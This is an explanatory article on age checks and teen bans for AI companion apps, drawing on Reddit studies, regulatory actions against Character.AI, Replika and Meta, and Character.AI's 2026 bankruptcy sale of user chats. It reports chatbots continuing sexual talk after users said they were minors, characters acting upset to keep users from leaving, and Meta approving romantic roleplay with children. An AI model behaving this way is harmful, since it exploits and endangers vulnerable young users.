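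*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, the study of teenagers' Reddit posts about companion chatbots, gives a rough idea of how well text alone can identify teenagers. Its language model was right about 95% of the posts it labelled as a teenager's, but it missed 26% of the posts that should have had that label. A model that reads months of chats has far more evidence than one that reads a single post. But people who post on Reddit about their problems with an app often mention school and parents, and the researchers did not verify anyone's age.

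### The case for the ban, and the cost of losing a companion

The argument for a ban begins with the failure of milder measures. Nolan recounts that a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein kept flirting with a journalist after she told it she was a child. A user in the Reddit study described a character that continued with sexual language and unwanted physical contact after being told the user was underage. These are single cases, but they show that stating an age did not reliably change the characters' behaviour.

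Better filters might block harmful content, but they would do less to prevent dependence, which can develop from innocent conversation. Reddit users described giving up sleep, schoolwork and friends, and one had a panic attack when the site was unavailable. Some characters acted upset when a user planned to be away. Common Sense Media says Character.AI may help with loneliness, though the evidence is shaky, and warns of unhealthy attachment.

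In the Reddit posts, which the researchers paraphrased to protect the writers, some of the young people affected asked for sensible limits and no sexual material rather than a ban. They said that teenagers mostly used the apps for comfort, creativity and getting through hard moments. One wrote that the app had helped them manage their mental health and was now closed to them because of their age. Another stopped using a platform that asked for a face check because they feared being hacked or identified. The study cannot show how common these views are, because the researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse.

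Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, welcomed the ban as a first step but said the company had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off users who had become dependent on its characters.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence on that worry. The study collected 30 cases in which a company altered or withdrew an AI companion, including Character.AI's ban. For 19 of them, it used software to analyze 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments written from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety immediately rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%, although the margin of error for the second figure includes no change. If 1% of posts expressed suicidal thoughts beforehand, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share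 to about 1.1%.

How a company makes the change seems to matter. Where users got no practical help, such as chat exports or referrals to mental health support, the immediate rise in the odds of posts expressing loneliness was about 49% larger. Stress, depression and suicidal expression rose more when the change interrupted the relationship itself than when it only made the companion worse. These are averages for whole Reddit communities, and most of the cases also affected adults. The study gives no separate figure for teenagers shut out of Character.AI.

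By these standards, Character.AI did better than many companies. It gave four weeks' notice, whereas 20 of the 30 changes came without adequate warning, and it left old chats readable. Still, four weeks is short for someone who has talked to a character every night for a year. The company could have closed open-ended chat to new minors immediately, reduced it for existing ones over several months, and offered those who were struggling a person to talk to. This would have exposed some teenagers to open-ended chat for longer, so it makes sense only if the content filters work during the transition.

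The other fear, which Anand raised himself, is that teenagers moved to worse apps. Evidence from other kinds of service shows that some children do switch, but no one has measured where Character.AI's teenagers went.

### Why a missed minor may cost more here

If ChatGPT mistakes a 14-year-old for an adult, the child gets a less guarded assistant but may still use it mostly for homework. The same mistake on Character.AI gives the child the access that the ban is meant to prevent. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* mentions reports of teenagers spending up to seven hours a day on the app, and notes that users receive emails from new characters to draw them into more chats.

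Correcting a user's age late also does harm. If the model takes six months to recognize that a girl is 15, she spends those months growing attached to a character and then loses it. On a general assistant, a late correction mostly means she starts getting hints instead of answers. Companion apps therefore need to establish a user's age early, which is the best argument for checking it before the first open-ended conversation, though the same rule would be excessive for a general assistant.

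The right age threshold depends only on the ratio between the harm of treating a minor as an adult and the harm of treating an adult as a minor. Both harms are greater on a companion app than on a general assistant, so a companion app does not necessarily need a stricter threshold. If both were five times as large, the threshold would be the same. A quick appeal for adults would justify a stricter one by reducing the harm of misclassifying them.

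Companion apps and general-purpose chatbots differ only in degree. Audits cited by Do and colleagues place erotic and romantic role-play among the most common uses of ChatGPT.

### Replika, Meta and smaller apps

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika, an app that gives each user a single companion, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app neither verified ages nor blocked people who said they were minors. Replika then removed erotic role-play for all users, including adults. *Me and My Bot* (2026) describes many users posting on Reddit about their grief and sense of betrayal. In 2025 the authority fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million. It found that Luka had no means of excluding minors in early 2023, despite claiming to exclude them, and that the checks it had added since were still deficient.

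Meta's AI characters are part of Instagram, Facebook and its other apps, so the company can use years of social media activity to predict a user's age. The scandal arose from how Meta treated teenagers it already knew about. In internal documents, it had approved assistants that would "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children", as a letter from state attorneys general put it, quoted in PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures*. Meta said the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them. Texas opened an investigation in August 2025, and Brazil gave the company 72 hours to take down sexual chatbots with childlike personas.

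Meta first proposed parental controls that would let parents block all AI characters or particular ones, and see which topics their teenager discussed. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready. The suspension covered accounts with a teenage birth date and those that its age prediction model flagged as likely to belong to teenagers. Meta had much less to lose from this than Character.AI, because teenagers could still use Instagram without the characters.

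Regulators have begun to examine smaller apps, which attract less attention from journalists. In October 2025 eSafety legally required the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to explain how they protect Australian children. US attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including the makers of Chai, Nomi and Replika. According to the State of Connecticut, they asked for safeguards including safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings. These safeguards would protect users of any age.

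App stores can also remove companion apps. But Do and colleagues note that after SpicyChat was removed from Apple's store, its users had to move to the website, which a phone's age signal does not reach.

### What the bankruptcy means for age data

Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general told the court two days later that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and privacy.

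By November 24, forty-two attorneys general opposed the planned sale outright. The sale covered the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Department of Justice, 2026). It also included IP addresses, location-related data and the risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged (Hong, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, 2026). Some of the chats were with "therapist" characters and concerned self-harm or eating disorders.

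The states pointed out that Character.AI had said in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the opening bid would not have required the buyer to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data. The investment firm Octave Advisors backs the bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it.

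Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says the new owner will keep the app running and receive user information so that people can keep their characters and chat histories. It denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. Under-18 users' accounts and associated data will not transfer. The court has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

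The exclusion meets an important part of the states' objection, but it is only as accurate as the age classification behind it. If 2.1 million accounts list a minor's age and 22% of minors claimed to be adults, as in Ofcom's survey of social media profiles, then about 590,000 more accounts belong to minors who gave adult birth dates. A model that found 88% of those accounts would leave about 71,000 in the sale, while one that found 45% would leave about 325,000. The true number could be higher, since the ban gave teenagers a new reason to lie about their age.

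Someone who was 17 when the ban began is now an adult, so their account may transfer, including everything they wrote as a minor. In their filing, the states ask the court to protect chats that users "created when they were minors", which is broader than the company's promise about under-18 users. The announcement also does not cover what will happen to the data that stays behind, or whether the teenagers will still be able to read their old chats.

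Character.AI's models are part of the sale. If they learned from children's conversations, leaving out minors' accounts would not undo that, even if the list of minors were correct. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) argues that the company may have built its core assets from data it had no right to collect, and that the court should pause the sale until it knows whether it did.

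A more cautious rule would exclude every chat from before a user's 18th birthday and every account the system had ever flagged, unless its owner had since passed an age check. Some adults would lose their histories, so the company should let them download a copy first.
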